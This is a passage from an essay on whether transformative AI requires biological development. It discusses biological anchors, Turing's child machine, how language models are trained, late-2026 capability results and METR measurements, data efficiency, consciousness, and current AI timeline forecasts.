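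This success provides little support for the biological part of the model. Alexander found that the forecast barely changes when every anchor is removed except the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. When available computation grows 10.7-fold a year, an anchor that is a thousand times too high delays the forecast by only about three years. So even if transformative AI arrives in 2030, the date will be weak evidence that its timing was related to the size of the genome or the history of nervous systems.

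## AI trained without biological development

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed that programmers build a machine resembling a child's mind and then educate it, instead of designing its knowledge. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped there was so little mechanism that people could easily program something like it. Seventy years later, Cotra tried to estimate what such training would cost.

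Turing proposed teaching a machine partly because programming it entirely by hand would take too long. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to hold a conversation that could pass for a person's. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years to fill that storage, if they discarded none of their work.

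Turing also compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than natural selection, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

### How developers make a language model

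Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, follow Turing's plan fairly closely. A developer starts with a short program that defines a network. The program splits text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention, an operation also used in AlphaFold 2, to give each token information from the tokens before it, and then processes each token separately with simple artificial units. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token.

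If each list has d numbers, a standard layer has about 12d² weights. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers in its smallest version:

12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million weights.

The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, including about 39 million in a table that converts 50,257 tokens into lists of numbers. GPT-3 used nearly the same design with 96 layers and lists of 12,288 numbers, which gives about 174 billion parameters. That is about 1,400 times as many, but the program that defines the network hardly changed.

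The weights start out random. During training, the computer compares the network's probabilities with the token that comes next in a piece of text. The error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. A probability of one in four gives an error of 2 bits, and one half gives 1 bit. The computer then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to more text.

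A network trained only in this way continues documents and is not much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check. For example, if correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, a model that solves a mathematics problem in four of 16 attempts has an average score of 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each attempt's score, which gives the four correct attempts +0.75 each and the other twelve −0.25. It then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the correct attempts more likely, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem.

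### The size of the program and the size of the weights

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has published a program that trains GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of C, without any machine-learning library. At 40 bytes a line, that is 40,000 bytes. A program of similar length could define the design of the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. That model's 405 billion weights take up 810 billion bytes at two bytes per weight, about 20 million times the size of Karpathy's program.

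Companies need far more code than this to spread the training over thousands of processors, prepare the data and check answers. But most of that code makes the training practical and does not describe the network, so it matters little for description length. The limit on a brain's innate design has a close parallel here. Let W be the finished weights, A the training program, T everything the network trains on, and S the random numbers used along the way. Then

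K(W) ≤ K(A) + K(T) + K(S) + c.

The training program is tiny, and a short generator can supply the random numbers, so nearly all the information in the weights must come from the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, but its weights can hold only about 0.4 bits per token. That is far too little to store all the text word for word, so training has to pick out regularities in it.

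In 2010 Kurzweil distinguished between a mind's compact design and the content it learns, and estimated that the design would take a million lines of code. A thousand lines were enough to define a network that can learn language, which supports his distinction. This also fits Myers's comparison of the brain to a processor without software, since an untrained network can do nothing useful.

Researchers at Google developed the layered attention design in 2017 to improve machine translation, and they kept it because it worked and ran quickly on graphics processors. Kurzweil had expected engineers to find the design by studying the brain. The idea of simple units with adjustable connections did come from neurons, but nobody has shown that brains compute anything like the calculation that adjusts the weights. The field found its design more as Turing's experimenter would, by trying changes and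 keeping the good ones, than by reverse engineering the brain.

Turing was wrong about how much education the machine would need. He assumed it would be about the same as for a human child.

### What trained systems could do by late 2026

The clearest results are in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force is smooth. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

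On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless a huge family of problems that look hard are all easy. The construction used in the proof could not have been in the training data. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the construction is completely new.

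METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability across many tasks by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These lengths are rough because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

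AI has also begun to speed up AI research, the step that Good's intelligence explosion depends on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

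METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, which had an obvious score.

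OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Developers built these systems without simulating cells, so Myers's 2010 premise is false as a general claim about machines that can do intellectual work. The argument from cells now depends on the possibility that brains have some ability that training cannot provide.

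### Do models need too much data?

A child encounters about 100 million words by early adolescence, or perhaps 130 million tokens. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 120,000 times as many tokens. This gap in training data is the largest measured difference between the two, and it supports Zador's view that brains start with something useful that artificial networks lack.

BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much more language AI models need to learn from than children do. Its main category limits training text to 100 million words, and a smaller one limits it to 10 million. The organisers found that the first round's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But many of the contest's tests concern grammar, such as whether a model prefers "the dogs near the gate bark" to "the dogs near the gate barks", so high scores on them do not show that a model can learn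 science or programming from so little text.

Some of the early entries also went through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, and no entry in the text-and-image category beat the organisers' baselines. The organisers limited training to ten passes through the text for 2025. Ten passes still add up to a billion words, ten times what a child hears. A child's supply of language is enough for a network to learn much of grammar, but no entry has achieved a child's general understanding.

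Counting only words makes children look more efficient than they are. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, often points to what they see. Suppose that the two optic nerves together have two million axons, each carrying one byte per second. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, so the total is

2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At 17 bits per token, Llama 3.1's training text comes to about 3.3 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a third of the data a child receives through vision. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision cannot account for most of the difference in language learning between children and language models.

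Evolution cannot have supplied the missing data directly either, because the genome is far too small to hold it, so it must mainly have provided a better way to learn. This shows how much training could improve, but it gives no reason to think that engineers must grow a brain to achieve that improvement.

A model that needs a lot of data can still become highly capable where data are plentiful. A developer trains a model once and then copies it, so the cost per copy can be small. Reinforcement learning also creates new experience whenever a computer can check the answers. The need for data matters more in subjects where each example requires a slow experiment, such as RNA folding. It could also matter for jobs that require learning from a few months of unusual experience, although a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

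### Text from human brains, and machines without bodies

Language models learn from text written almost entirely by people, whose brains grew through biological development. In this sense, today's AI required biological development, but engineers can use the results of that development without repeating it.

A more serious worry is that a system trained on human writing might never get much beyond what people know, but this is clearly wrong in some fields. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and became stronger than any human player. It played 44 million games against itself, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day. The new proofs in mathematics are better evidence, because mathematics is much broader than chess and the models combined human knowledge with results that nobody had found. But chess and mathematics both have precise tests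 of success, so these examples show much less about fields in which only people can judge the work.

Turing anticipated the objection that a machine without a body cannot learn as a child does. He responded with the example of Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before the age of two and later graduated from college. He argued that education needs two-way communication but no particular senses. Keller still had a body, with touch, movement and hunger, so her example proves less than Turing wanted. Language models have since provided more direct evidence, because they can prove theorems and write software though they have never had a body.

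AI models have no bodies, so they still need a robot or a person to repair a pipe or run an assay, and laboratory work will continue to limit progress in medicine. These physical limits could slow the wider changes that people expect from a singularity. They affect AI research less, since most of its experiments run on computers, although people still have to build the chips and power stations.

### Open-ended work

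The best current evidence against a very early singularity comes from tasks without a clear score. In METR's November tests, staff asked models to design new evaluations for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff found none of the designs useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

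Tests on ordinary work give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents wrote research papers on open-ended questions, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

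According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. METR's time horizon is the task length at which agents succeed half the time, so the horizon for this work in October was probably about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

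The gap is wider when agents must be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports that Naam's figures for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times higher. Critics reply that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. Both points could narrow the gap, but neither is likely to explain a factor of more than 30 by itself.

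This evidence does little to support the argument from cells. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning most easily. That partly explains the pattern without any appeal to embryos. But OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so some ordinary engineering is evidently hard for them too. If models continue to do badly at open-ended work for years while their other abilities improve, that will strengthen the case that brains have something training lacks.

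### Consciousness and being alive

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has argued that the present kind of AI is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Like Chalmers, he begins by separating intelligence from consciousness. People tend to think the two go together because they do in humans.

Seth then questions the assumption that consciousness is a kind of computation. Like Jones, he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what a neuron does from what it is made of, and his reason is that a neuron's activity also keeps it alive. Seth thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the condition of the body, including its temperature, blood chemistry and heartbeat. On his account, emotions and the sense of being a self come from that regulation, which matters because a living thing must continually maintain itself or die. A computer has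 no comparable need to maintain its own chemistry. A simulated storm does not make anything wet, and Seth sees no reason to assume that a simulated brain would feel anything.

A simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm makes nothing wet, so the comparison with a storm does not settle whether a computer could be conscious. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like adding or more like getting wet. If it is more like adding, a computer could have it. Every creature known to be conscious is alive, but each one also evolved and contains carbon, so these examples do not show which of those features matters.

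Chalmers supports the opposite view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person would behave normally and report the same experiences. If consciousness faded during the operation, the person would be wrong about their own experience while reasoning well about everything else, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Seth replies that such chips may be impossible. Some neurons appear to fire partly to clear the waste from their own metabolism, so an exact replacement might need a metabolism too. A defender of Chalmers could answer that the chip only has to track the waste as a number and fire at the right times. But whether that would preserve experience as well as behaviour is the original question, so neither argument is decisive.

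If Seth is right, a brain organoid could be a better candidate for consciousness than the most capable language model. This would matter a great deal for how people should treat each, but it would not change what either can do.

### Current forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

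Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their minds in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because of METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. They had already moved their model towards this kind of evidence. They used to extrapolate METR's time horizons, but they say nobody knows what length of task corresponds to fully automated programming, so they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, because a speed of 1 means no help, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If AI makes programmers twice as fast today as they would be without it, the next two doublings would make them three and then five times as fast.

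This method relies on a trend continuing well beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. It concludes that a simple extrapolation leads to AI that fully automates its own improvement in less than a year. Naam thinks the data from OpenAI and Google contradict such forecasts. The evidence from open-ended tasks is a good reason to doubt the 2027 date, but it does not support a particular later one.

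A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives much later dates. Respondents estimated when AI would outperform strong professionals, those at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. The institute ran the survey in April and May, before the autumn's proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. The survey's milestone is also harder to reach than an automated AI researcher, because a single occupation in which AI falls short is enough to delay it. These differences explain some of the gap of more than twenty years, but surely not all of it.

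Kapoor and colleagues give no date. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how soon society is transformed. Their position allows for a superhuman researcher in a few years and a much slower transformation of everything else.

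None of these forecasts relies on an estimate of when anyone will simulate a cell. The AI Futures Project uses measurements of AI systems and their use, whereas Cotra still needed biological anchors in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about performance at work, and Kapoor and colleagues base their case on open-ended tests and the behaviour of institutions. They discuss biology only in relation to medicine, asking how drug testing could become faster once AI has made new drugs easier to discover.
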